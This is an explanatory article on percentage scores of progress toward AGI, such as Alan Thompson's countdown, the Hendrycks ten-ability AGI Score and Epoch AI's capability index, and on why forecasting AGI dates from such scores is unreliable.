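# Percentage scores of progress toward AGI and what they can say about timelines

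## What does it mean to be a given percentage of the way to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a broad range of abilities. Since 2020, several people and research groups have tried to express how close existing systems are to AGI as a percentage, with 100% meaning AGI. Some readers have used these percentages to estimate when AGI will arrive.

Percentage scores for the same system can differ widely. OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The AI consultant Alan D. Thompson (2020–2026) put it at 48% in *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, a running tally on his website. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) added up its marks in ten mental abilities to get 27%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combined the same ten marks by a rule that penalises unevenness and got about 7%. For GPT-5, released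 in August 2025, the second and third methods yield 57% and 24%, while Thompson gives 88% to the model he regards as its equivalent.

Fourati and Hendrycks's group agree on what GPT-4 can do, since they use the same ten scores. They differ only on how to combine those scores into one. The 48% and 27% figures, by contrast, are based on different lists of abilities, ways of awarding points, and definitions of AGI.

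The term AGI has been loosely defined from the start. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026). Today's scorers each add their own human standard. Thompson uses the median human and requires a body that can act on the physical world, while Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult and deliberately leave out motor skills and touch. A robot that learns to assemble furniture would therefore raise Thompson's percentage but not that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

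### Building a composite index

Most percentage scores of progress toward AGI are composite indices, single numbers computed from several separate measurements. Governments and international bodies have long used such indices to compare countries on things like competitiveness or sustainability, and the same method applies to AI. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* sets out the full procedure. The main steps are to define the concept and choose its components, measure each one, convert the measurements to a common scale, give each a weight (the share of the total it can contribute), and combine them using a rule such as an average.

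To see what each step does, suppose a scorer picks reading, memory and puzzle-solving as the components of an index and tests one AI system on all three.

| Component | Floor | Human standard | System's result | Common scale (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: right answers out of 100 | 25 | 85 | 79 | 90 |
| Memory: words recalled after a day | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Puzzles: number solved in an hour | 0 | 40 | 20 | 50 |

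The raw results come in different units, so the scorer rescales each one by subtracting the component's floor and dividing by the difference between the human standard and the floor. The reading floor is 25 because blind guessing gets a quarter of the four-option questions right. The system's reading score is therefore (79 − 25) / (85 − 25), or 90%.

The same three test results can give different totals. With equal weights and an ordinary average, the total is (90 + 10 + 50) / 3 = 50%. A scorer who thinks reading matters most might give it 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, for a total of 66%. Keeping the weights equal but using the geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) gives 36%. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average when scores are uneven, so it allows less compensation, meaning that a high score on one component does less to offset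 a low score on another.

No statistical rule determines which version is correct. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, compares building an index to a modeller's craft and says that an index is justified by its fitness for purpose and its acceptance by peers. It also describes a long-running dispute. Some statisticians think a single summary figure captures something real and gets policymakers' attention. Others would stop at the list of components because they regard any weighting as arbitrary. For AGI, Burnell and colleagues also stop at the list, proposing an ability profile of ten separate scores that each show where a system falls within a sample of human test-takers. They do not add them up.

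### Judgement, rubric and statistical index

Among those who do publish a single number, there are three quite different ways of getting it.

Thompson sets his percentage by his own judgement. He follows AI and robotics news, decides which announcements count as milestones, and raises the total by as much as he thinks each one deserves. The total had reached 98% by July 2026. He publishes his reasons for the increases, but uses no formula to decide how many points an announcement adds.

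Hendrycks and colleagues compute their percentage from a rubric, a set of written rules for turning observed performance into points. Arithmetic is worth two points, planning one, and so on up to 100, at which point they consider a system to be AGI. Graders must still judge whether a system can do a task, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. But a critic can see how many points each task earned and dispute a specific score.

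The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, has no endpoint. It combines AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The version documented in June 2026 uses 41 of them. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several, and a model rates higher if it does well on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI compares the index to the Elo ratings used in chess, which have no maximum. Elo ratings can be used to predict who is likely to beat whom, but they don't measure what fraction of perfect chess a player has mastered. An ECI of 150 is likewise not a fraction of AGI.

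### From a score to a date

A percentage with an endpoint invites a simple sum. If a system stands at S% and the score has been rising by r points a year, AGI is (100 − S) / r years away. At 50%, with ten points a year, that makes five years. The sum is only as good as four assumptions behind it:

1. Coverage: the components include everything that AGI needs.
2. Endpoint: a score of 100% is AGI.
3. Scale: equal numbers of points are equal amounts of progress.
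4. Pace: the past rate continues, or the score follows some other law that the forecaster knows.

All four assumptions hold on a road journey. A driver who has covered 200 of 400 kilometres in two hours can expect to arrive in about two more. Distance is all that separates the driver from the town, the town stays at kilometre 400, every kilometre is the same length, and the speed limit is the same in both halves of the journey. Each assumption is harder to justify when the destination is AGI.

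The score depends on which abilities the index covers. If the system has no manual skill, adding that as a fourth equal component to the three-part index above cuts the score from 50% to about 38%, although the system hasn't changed. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their conception of intelligence is not exhaustive. Burnell and colleagues argue that existing measures miss parts of human cognition, and they find large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

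Coverage can also fail when a component is on the list but its test measures something else. Psychologists encountered this problem early because they can't check a personality test against a direct measurement of personality. They call the missing property construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives an example using two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If models' MATH scores correlated no better with their FrontierMath scores than with their scores on geography trivia, it would be hard to argue that either benchmark measures mathematical ability in particular, since both might be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

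The endpoint depends on the human standard. In the example, raising the reading standard from 85 right answers to 97 lowers the system's total from 50% to 45%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% on their scale stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. Thompson objects that AGI has always meant the average human and that expert performance belongs to superintelligence. Burnell and colleagues describe several possible thresholds on their profiles, including beating the median of their human sample in all ten faculties and reaching the 99th percentile in all ten. Their sample would consist of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so its median would differ from Thompson's average human.

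A system might get full marks on every separate test and still fail at work that needs several abilities at once. This is partly why Burnell and colleagues include problem solving and social cognition among their ten faculties, since both require a system to combine the other eight.

Equal points mean equal progress only if the score is an interval scale, one on which equal differences represent equal amounts of what is being measured. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale for temperature because the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Finishing places in a race do not form one, because the runner in second place may be a second behind the winner and ten minutes ahead of the runner in third.

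People who build indices sometimes deliberately choose a scale that gives equal gains unequal weight. The OECD's handbook describes a United Nations index of countries' technology that enters telephones and electricity as logarithms, so that each gain counts for less as the level rises. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 telephones per thousand people to 20 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. The designers judged that telephones matter most early in development. Someone who disagreed could have used the raw numbers, and the same country would have shown a different rate of progress.

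Epoch AI describes its index (ECI) as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. One example is the time horizon measured by the testing organisation METR. This is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. When the index was launched, a five-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a model with a one-hour horizon would gain three hours from a ten-point rise, reaching four hours, and another twelve from the next ten points, reaching sixteen.

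Benchmarks also saturate, which means that scores get so close to the ceiling that further gains no longer show. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives one to three years as the usual time this takes. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with a simplified model. In its example, a score well below a benchmark's ceiling gives an ECI estimate of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% on the same benchmark gives 176, give or take 4, which is about five times the uncertainty. The essay warns against relying on the exact curves, but uncertainty grows near the ceiling because a moderately better model and a much better one get almost the same score there. In a composite score, a saturated benchmark stops adding points however much the ability it measures improves.

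Predicting a date from a score also requires an assumption about pace. The rate need not be constant, as long as the forecaster knows how it changes. A score that was certain to double every two years would give a date as surely as one that rose by ten points a year. But the forecaster needs a reason to think that the missing points will come in the way the earlier ones did. In the three-part example, with equal weights, the system lacks 50 points, of which about 3 are in reading, about 17 in puzzles and 30 in memory. Suppose that the score has been rising by ten points a year, entirely because of gains in reading and puzzles. At that rate, reading and puzzles reach their human standards in two years, and the score then stays at 70% until somebody finds a way to improve memory.

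## What happened to the dates drawn from Alan Thompson's countdown?

All four dates passed before the countdown reached 100%. Readers of Alan Thompson's website had calculated them in 2023 by extrapolating his percentages, and they fell between January 2025 and October 2026. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* stood at 99% on 11 November 2026.

Whether falling one point short is a near miss depends on what the points represent. Thompson awards them by judgement, so the only way to find out is to check in his log what he awarded them for.

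### How the countdown works

Thompson's standard for AGI is the median human, whom he pictures as a 30-year-old woman from India who works as a product manager and speaks two languages. She has an IQ of around 100 and can hold about seven items in working memory. She can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but she can't build a house. Thompson keeps a table of such abilities, along with senses like smell and touch, and ticks the ones he thinks AI had acquired by each year.

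Elsewhere on the page he sets a higher standard, requiring a machine to understand the world as well as any human in practically every field. That is closer to his definition of superintelligence. But when he explains a score, he usually compares the machine with the median human.

One reader objected to Thompson's requirement that AGI have a body, arguing that Stephen Hawking's intelligence didn't depend on being able to move. Thompson replied that Hawking had two decades of full physical experience before his illness began to weaken him, and that all the major IQ tests for children involve handling blocks or other objects. Hawking's case supports the idea that a mind needs a body while it develops more strongly than the idea that a finished mind must have one. The disagreement matters for the dates because most of the percentage points Thompson has added since 2024 were for robots.

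Thompson gives some entries in his dated log a score, which may match or exceed the last one, and marks the others "INFO". He has not published weights for his scoring, so nobody could have calculated in advance that Gato would add eight points. Gato was a 2022 Google DeepMind system that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. In February 2025 the robot maker Figure announced Helix, a model that controls humanoid robots. Thompson remarked that Gato had done some of the same things nearly three years earlier, and gave Helix two points.

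Thompson sometimes raises the score for announced plans as well as results. He raised it from 96% to 97% in January 2026, when Google and Boston Dynamics announced that they aimed to put Google's robot-control models into the Atlas humanoid.

| Date | Score | Points per month since the row above | What Thompson credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 20% | – | The Transformer, the design behind today's language models |
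| November 2020 | 30% | 0.26 | GPT-3 |
| May 2022 | 39% | 0.50 | Gato |
| March 2023 | 48% | 0.90 | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | 64% | 1.78 | FunSearch, a language-model system that found new mathematical results |
| December 2024 | 88% | 2.00 | OpenAI's o3 reasoning model |
| November 2025 | 96% | 0.73 | Nested Learning, a Google design for models that keep learning |
| July 2026 | 98% | 0.25 | Gemini Robotics 2, Google DeepMind's models for controlling robots |
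| September 2026 | 99% | 0.50 | Figure's Helix 2.5 |

The score rose eight times as fast in 2024 as it did between November 2025 and July 2026. The faster rate in the last row is based on a single point, so it is weak evidence of a recovery. Over the year to November 2026, Thompson added three points, or 0.25 a month.

This slowdown doesn't show that AI research slowed. Thompson added 40 points between March 2023 and December 2024, only six of them for robots. Most of the rest were for language models, including five points each for Google's Gemini Ultra and OpenAI's o1. He added 11 points between December 2024 and September 2026, nine of them for robots.

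Software advances that would once have raised the score no longer did. In July 2024, Thompson added a point when Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal standard, and he added nothing. He also added nothing for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to partners in September 2026. Thompson wrote that he was waiting for progress on adaptive learning (a system's ability to keep learning after training), dexterity and the senses.

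### The milestones that Thompson set in advance

Thompson tied parts of the scale to specific abilities by publishing three milestones for the range from 50% to 80%. The score can be checked against these milestones without relying on anyone's curve.

| Milestone | Ability that Thompson expected | What took the score to or past it | When Thompson judged that AI had the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
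| About 50% | Truthfulness | A Harvard paper on making models more truthful (June 2023) | October 2026, at 99% |
| About 60% | An autonomous robot backed by a language model | Gemini Ultra's exam results (December 2023) | No single date |
| About 80% | Making coffee in a strange kitchen | The o1 reasoning model (September 2024) | September 2026, at 99% |

The Harvard paper was at least about truthfulness. Its method finds the parts of a language model whose activity best tracks whether a statement is true, then shifts that activity while the model answers. But a technique for improving truthfulness falls short of a truthful model, and Thompson's own table has a cross next to truthfulness for every year up to 2025.

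Thompson declared the milestone cleared after tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. On questions that it couldn't answer correctly, Argon made up an answer 15% of the time and otherwise replied that it didn't know. GPT-6 Astra made up an answer 51% of the time. Thompson argued that Argon had met the median human standard, citing research in which people told one or two lies a day. This is a poor comparison because a liar knows the truth, whereas a language model that invents an answer may have no better one available. A fairer test would put the same questions to ordinary people and count their invented answers.

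The 60% milestone is the clearest mismatch. In March 2023 Thompson wrote that the countdown "requires physical embodiment to get to 60%". That December he raised the score from 56% to 61% for Gemini Ultra, which has no body. The model had scored 90.04% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and could take in images, audio and video. By Thompson's own figures, the average human scores 34.5% on this exam and GPT-4 scores 86.4%. He was therefore raising the score for an improvement far above the level of the median human, where his scale was meant to end.

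In his defence, robots that used language models existed by then. Two months earlier he had given a point for connecting ChatGPT to Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Whether that satisfied the milestone depends on how much the robot had to do by itself.

The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In early September 2024, with the score at 76%, the robot maker 1X released videos of its NEO humanoid. Thompson wrote that NEO had walked into a strange house and made coffee, though he put a question mark beside its use of the available tools, and he gave it no points. Later that month he raised the score by five points, to above 80%, for o1, mainly because of its results on exams and on his own test prompts.

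Thompson's table still has a cross against coffee for both 2024 and 2025. Two years after the NEO videos, he wrote that Helix 2.5 had fulfilled Wozniak's test. Figure had shown robots tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. This may well be harder than making coffee, but it isn't the task he had named.

### The last point

The published list of milestones stops at 80%. The test that now matters most is furniture assembly, which comes from Thompson's description of the median human. In July 2026 he noted that a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. He judged this below median human reliability and left the furniture test open.

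AI systems have since become much better at working out how furniture goes together. Epoch AI built three pieces of IKEA furniture, making deliberate mistakes and photographing the work at various stages. Each model received the manual and a photograph, and had to spot the errors or give the next step. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 80% of the photographs, up from 28% for the best model of November 2025. But Thompson reports that in separate tests with real robot arms, only 10% of attempts to insert a part with millimetre precision succeeded. Flat-pack furniture needs this kind of precision for its dowels and cam locks.

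In November 2026, Thompson wrote that the final 1% was still open because nobody had demonstrated furniture-style assembly with several fasteners. Yet the ability table on the same page has a tick beside IKEA furniture for 2026. It also has a tick for touch, which the table defines as detecting temperature, texture and pressure, though he described temperature and texture as unsolved in another November entry.

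Thompson has also changed the requirement for the last point. In September 2026 he required multi-step assembly at the reliability of an average human. In October he wrote that the point rested on "a single demonstration". These standards are very different, because a robot that fails nine times out of ten can still produce one successful demonstration.

Thompson also writes that no single platform has to do everything, and that abilities demonstrated across different systems are enough. The countdown could therefore reach 100% with one robot that assembles furniture, another that makes beds and a language model that passes exams, even though his definition of AGI describes a single machine.

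### Four dates from readers

Three readers made the forecasts, not Thompson, although he published them under a heading about predicted AGI dates. In *The sky is delivering*, one of his half-yearly reviews of AI, Thompson (2025) writes that he generally doesn't make predictions and prefers to show people the curves.

| Made in | Reader | Method | Date for 100% | Score on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
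| June 2023 | Dennis Xiloj | GPT-4, working from the log | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | BeginningInfluence55 | Polynomial regression | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | SecretMan | A chart, with no method given | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 | Dennis Xiloj | GPT-4, working from the log | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

Xiloj's second forecast used six more months of data than his first but was less accurate. It predicted a date almost six months earlier, presumably because Thompson had been adding points more quickly. To reach 100% by that date, Thompson would have had to add 36 points in the 13 months after December 2023, but he added only 24.

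Polynomial regression fits a curve that can bend, which suits a series that has been speeding up. Thompson doesn't give the reader's formula, but three entries from the log are enough to illustrate the idea. The score was 30% in November 2020, 39% in May 2022 and 54% at the end of July 2023. A straight line from the first of these to the last rises by 0.75 points a month and gets to 100% in August 2028. The simplest bending curve through all three is

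score = 30 + 0.179t + 0.0179t²

where t is the number of months since November 2020. It gets to 100% in September 2025, almost three years sooner. It would also put the score at about 135% in November 2026, since nothing in the formula stops it at 100. The choice between these two lines has to come from some view of how AI progress works, because three past scores can't settle it.

The forecasts' error in time is more informative than their error in points. The countdown has stood at 96% or higher since November 2025, so anyone who predicted 100% for a date in the following year was going to be within four points. The July 2023 forecast was only one point off after more than three years, which is less impressive for that reason. The error in time is still growing. By 11 November 2026, Xiloj's dates were about 21 and 16 months overdue, SecretMan's was more than three months overdue, and the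 October date had only just passed.

### What the missed dates refute

The readers' curves were wrong, whatever Thompson's score measures, because each curve was a prediction of that score and the score fell short of it.

The missed dates are much weaker evidence against the score itself, because someone can extrapolate badly from an accurate measure. A correct date wouldn't have done much to support the score either, since Thompson decides when it reaches 100%. If he had accepted the NEO videos as passing the coffee test and been generous about everything else, the countdown could have finished in July 2025, as Xiloj predicted, without any machine being more capable. The milestones are stronger evidence against the score, because Thompson chose them himself and then, at 60% and 80%, moved the total past them for unrelated achievements.

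One strength of the countdown is that Thompson publishes a reason for every step, so readers can see that the points for Gemini Ultra had nothing to do with robots. He also appears to have left the old scores alone. A copy of *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* from March 2025 has the same percentages as the November 2026 version for the entries they share, although he has since added an item about a smell sensor and removed a note about a rumour. The scores in two of his half-yearly reviews also match the log. *The sky is delivering* gave 94% in June 2025, and *The sky is supernatural* (Thompson, 2025) gave 96% that December.

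Thompson's strongest defence is that 100% may be set too high. If so, AGI may have arrived while the countdown was still running, and the missed dates would count less against it. Several prominent people said in 2026 that AGI had arrived. In March, Mark Gubrud, who used the term in 1997, declared it achieved, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang did the same a day later. Ali Ghodsi of Databricks followed in May and the computer scientist Paul Graham in August. Thompson (2026) cites this kind of opinion in *The sky is massive*, where he writes that many experts now consider AGI achieved. The countdown was at 97% when Gubrud and Huang spoke, so by their standard it was conservative, as its title says.

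But people have been declaring for years that AGI is here. In one example from Thompson's log, Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, called GPT-3 AGI when the score was 30%. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google wrote in October 2023, when the score was about 55%, that AGI had already arrived. Depending on which expert one believes, AGI arrived at 30%, 55% or 97% on the same scale, so a forecaster can defend almost any failed date by lowering the endpoint afterwards.

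Thompson has been inconsistent about the endpoint too, although he accuses Hendrycks and colleagues of moving the goalposts with their AGI Score. In February 2025 he wrote that the countdown would hit 100% as soon as the combination of multimodal models and humanoid robots came to life. A month later, Google showed a version of Gemini controlling a humanoid made by Apptronik, and Thompson raised the score from 91% to 92%. He may have had something more capable in mind, but readers couldn't tell from what he wrote how much more capable it had to be.

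At the past year's rate of 0.25 points a month, the countdown would gain its last point four months after September 2026 and reach 100% in January 2027. That rate gives little idea of when a robot will assemble a dresser, because Thompson awarded the previous points for other things, including tidying homes and an announced partnership. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, has a related test, which requires robots to manage 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings from voice commands alone. In August 2026 he thought this was at least two or three years away and might take ten. By October he thought it could happen within one or two years.

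## How does the ten-part AGI Score work?

Hendrycks and colleagues set the points in advance, unlike Thompson. For example, a model earns both points for arithmetic if it scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and still does well when a grader rewords the questions.

The AGI Score takes its list of abilities from psychology, which is unusual. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have debated general intelligence mostly without referring to research on human intelligence tests, even though that research has its own definition of the term.

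### The theory behind the ten abilities

The list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory draws on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for a few hidden variables that could explain why people's scores on different tests rise and fall together.

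Suppose a psychologist gives a thousand people tests of vocabulary, history, mental rotation and paper folding. The vocabulary and history scores have a correlation of 0.64, and so do the rotation and folding scores. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Every other pair, such as vocabulary and folding, has a correlation of 0.32.

Two hidden abilities would explain this pattern, one verbal and one visual. If each test has a correlation of 0.8 with the ability behind it (its factor loading), two tests of the same ability will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Tests of different abilities would be uncorrelated if the abilities were unrelated. Their observed correlation of 0.32 equals 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, which implies that the two abilities correlate at 0.5. People with strong verbal ability therefore tend to have strong visual ability too, and a psychologist might attribute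 this to a more general ability that contributes to both.

CHC theory has the same shape on a larger scale. General intelligence, known as g, is at the top, followed by broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed, and then dozens of narrow ones such as induction and spatial scanning. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and note that almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals moved towards it around the 2000s. Kevin McGrew, one of the co-authors, is a leading writer on the theory.

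The method depends entirely on differences between people. If all thousand people had exactly the same vocabulary, researchers could learn nothing about verbal ability from their vocabulary scores. The method would therefore miss any ability that all healthy adults share equally, even if machines lacked it.

### Ten points for each ability

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten components worth ten points each. They gave reasoning the same weight as the other components because reasoning tests may not predict AI's performance on other mental tests as strongly as they predict people's. The strong relationship in people might otherwise justify giving reasoning more weight.

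| Ability | How the ten points divide | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 | +7 |
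| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, links between them 2 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding invented answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images and video 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0 | 6 | +6 |
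| Speed | Ten timed tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **27** | **57** | **+30** |

Hendrycks and colleagues first announced a score of 58% for GPT-5, but the project's website gives 57%. The extra point was in working memory, which their summary table scored as 5 even though the detailed scores (two points for text, one for vision and one for links) add up to 4.

The components don't match CHC's broad abilities one for one. General knowledge combines two of them, and speed draws on three. Hendrycks and colleagues pair many of their tasks with a narrow ability from the theory, but they name none for theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe), planning, invented answers or the quality of a synthetic voice. These tasks are worth ten points in total.

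*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its ten areas in advance, which prevents anyone from dropping the areas where a model does badly without openly revising the definition. But it distinguishes CHC theory, which has an independent origin, from the later decisions about how to adapt tests to AI, how to weight them and who certifies the result. Research on people can support the choice of areas, but it can't settle whether planning should carry one point or four.

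### Where GPT-5 gained, and where it can't gain any more

At least 12 of the 30 points by which GPT-5 outscores GPT-4 required the ability to handle images or sound. Six were in auditory processing, four were in visual processing, and two were in working memory, where they made up the entire gain. Hendrycks and colleagues recorded GPT-4 as unable to process images or sound. These gains are real, but GPT-5 already has all four points for speech recognition, so later models can't improve on its score there.

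GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. These three abilities account for more than half of the points it still lacks (23 of 43).

GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so further improvement in those areas can't raise its total. The hardest mathematics problems in the rubric come from school competitions, undergraduate probability and multivariable calculus, so a model that already had full marks would gain no points for winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

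This makes sense for a definition based on a well-educated adult, who doesn't need to win medals. But it means the AGI Score isn't a general measure of AI progress.

Similar limits apply within the abilities. A grader gives one point for proficiency in physics, chemistry or biology and two points for proficiency in any two of them, so the third science adds no points. Visual perception includes five skills, which range from recognising photographs to spotting physically impossible events in videos. A model gets two points for mastering any one of these skills and two more only when it has mastered all five.

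The score gives four points for avoiding invented answers. A model passes if it invents answers less than 5% of the time on SimpleQA, a quiz of short factual questions that it must answer without looking anything up. The rubric lists no partial credit, so cutting the rate from 50% to 6% would add nothing to the score, while cutting it from 6% to 4% could add all four points. The size of a change in the score may therefore not reflect how much a model has improved.

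### What a grader does

Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give sample questions and often name an existing test with a pass mark, but they did not compile a dataset that a computer can grade. Graders instead try the tasks on a model, using the best tests available at the time, and award the points themselves.

The paper gives two main reasons for this. Automatic tests usually cover only part of the ability they are meant to measure. AI companies also sometimes train their models on questions very similar or identical to those in a test, so a high score may partly reflect practice. A grader can respond by rewording the questions or finding new ones. But two graders may then use different tests, and a score awarded in 2027 could rest on harder or easier questions than one awarded in 2025.

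On-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 made its largest gain, shows how the points work.

| Part | Points | Named test and pass mark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | Percentile among people on Raven's Progressive Matrices | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 90% on Natural Plan and on the BlocksWorld part of PlanBench | 0 | 1 |
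| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 | 0 |

A theory-of-mind question might describe Mary picking up a can of crisps in a shop and walking to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the task is to work out whether she is likely to know that. A planning question might require an itinerary for a two-week trip to three cities, with direct flights between only some of them and a friend to meet on certain days.

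Raven's matrices are grids of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker has to find the rule that determines the missing shape. Hendrycks and colleagues use two sets of these puzzles, each presented in both pictures and words. For each format, they average the model's percentile across the two sets. The model gets no points if its average is below the 50th percentile, one point if it is from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points if it is at or above the 90th.

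A model at the 55th percentile in both the word and picture formats gets one point for each, or two in total. If it improves to the 85th percentile in both, it still gets two. A model at the 95th percentile in words and the 30th in pictures also gets two. GPT-5 received two points for induction, but the published scores don't show which kind of result it had.

The puzzle sets are private, so AI companies can't train on them, but outsiders can't repeat the test either. An independent grader would have to use other matrix puzzles and might get a different percentile.

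In the card-sorting test, a player has to guess the sorting rule by being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule then changes without warning. One grader might give the model only the basic instructions, while another might also hint that the rule can change. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition doesn't state whether performance that depends on prompting is enough.

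Graders also have to decide whether a model that reaches a pass mark earns the points. For theory of mind, reaching the marks is necessary for the two points but not sufficient, so a grader may want further evidence. For deduction, reaching the mark is sufficient only if the model also passes checks for memorisation and robustness. Neither rule specifies how far performance may fall on reworded questions before the model loses its points.

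The score also depends on the model's settings. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which the software sets how long to deliberate. With more deliberation, the model might score higher on reasoning but lower on speed, because thinking time counts towards the limit in timed tasks.

A disagreement about memory storage could change the score the most. To test memory storage, a grader gives the model something to remember, such as a phone number, a short story or a user's punctuation preference. After the equivalent of two days or a week of other activity, the grader starts a new session and asks about it, with external tools switched off.

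ChatGPT already had a memory feature before OpenAI released GPT-5, according to an April 2025 entry in *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*. A grader who regards such a feature as part of the system might give GPT-5 points for remembering the phone number and the punctuation, while one who regards it as an external tool would give none. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero out of ten.

Having several people grade the same model independently and compare their points task by task would show how much such judgements affect the score. Hendrycks and colleagues report no such test, so the 57% comes without a margin of error.

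### Does a theory about people fit AI?

*a bad definition of agi*, a post on LessWrong, calls the definition "very broken" and objects that it relies on anthropocentric theory. The objection has some force because CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and the abilities of AI systems needn't vary in the same ways. For example, the theory separates storing memories from retrieving them because people can be better at one than at the other.

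A test can also measure different things in a person and a machine. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a factor loading shows an association in a statistical model, not a mechanism inside the mind. To compare families of AI models, researchers would need separate evidence that the test questions measure the same thing in each.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks in the AGI Score for working memory in text, which a grader tests with tasks such as repeating or reversing a short list. A person has to remember the list to do this, but a language model can still read it in its input. GPT-4's full marks didn't mean it had all the working memory it needed, since Hendrycks and colleagues also write that its imprecise working memory limited its ability to read long documents and proofread.

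A division of abilities that fits AI systems at one time may not fit them a few years later. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reports that on one set of four benchmarks, a single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation in scores in 2023–2024. Once models that reason at length before answering had arrived, this fell to 64%, and a second dimension accounted for about 35%, so the scores were less closely correlated than before. But four benchmarks are far too few to show whether ten human abilities are the right division.

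The same work describes a case in which psychological tests designed for humans failed to predict how language models behave. The models' rankings on the tests didn't match their rankings on corresponding practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This counts less against the AGI Score because the score tests abilities such as algebra, which a model has to demonstrate, rather than attitudes, which a model can claim without acting on them.

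Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their score doesn't require AI abilities to have the same structure as human ones. Their standard is a well-educated adult, so a list of what such adults can do is a sensible place to start, even if machines do those things differently. Weighting the abilities equally already allows for the possibility that they relate to one another differently in AI.

This is a good defence of the AGI Score as a checklist. If the total only describes how a model did on the listed tasks, the graders mainly need to have chosen a fair sample and marked it correctly. To predict how a model will do on other tasks, a forecaster also needs evidence that the score predicts performance on them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related point that breadth in this definition means covering many areas, and doesn't include a test of whether abilities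 transfer to unfamiliar conditions.

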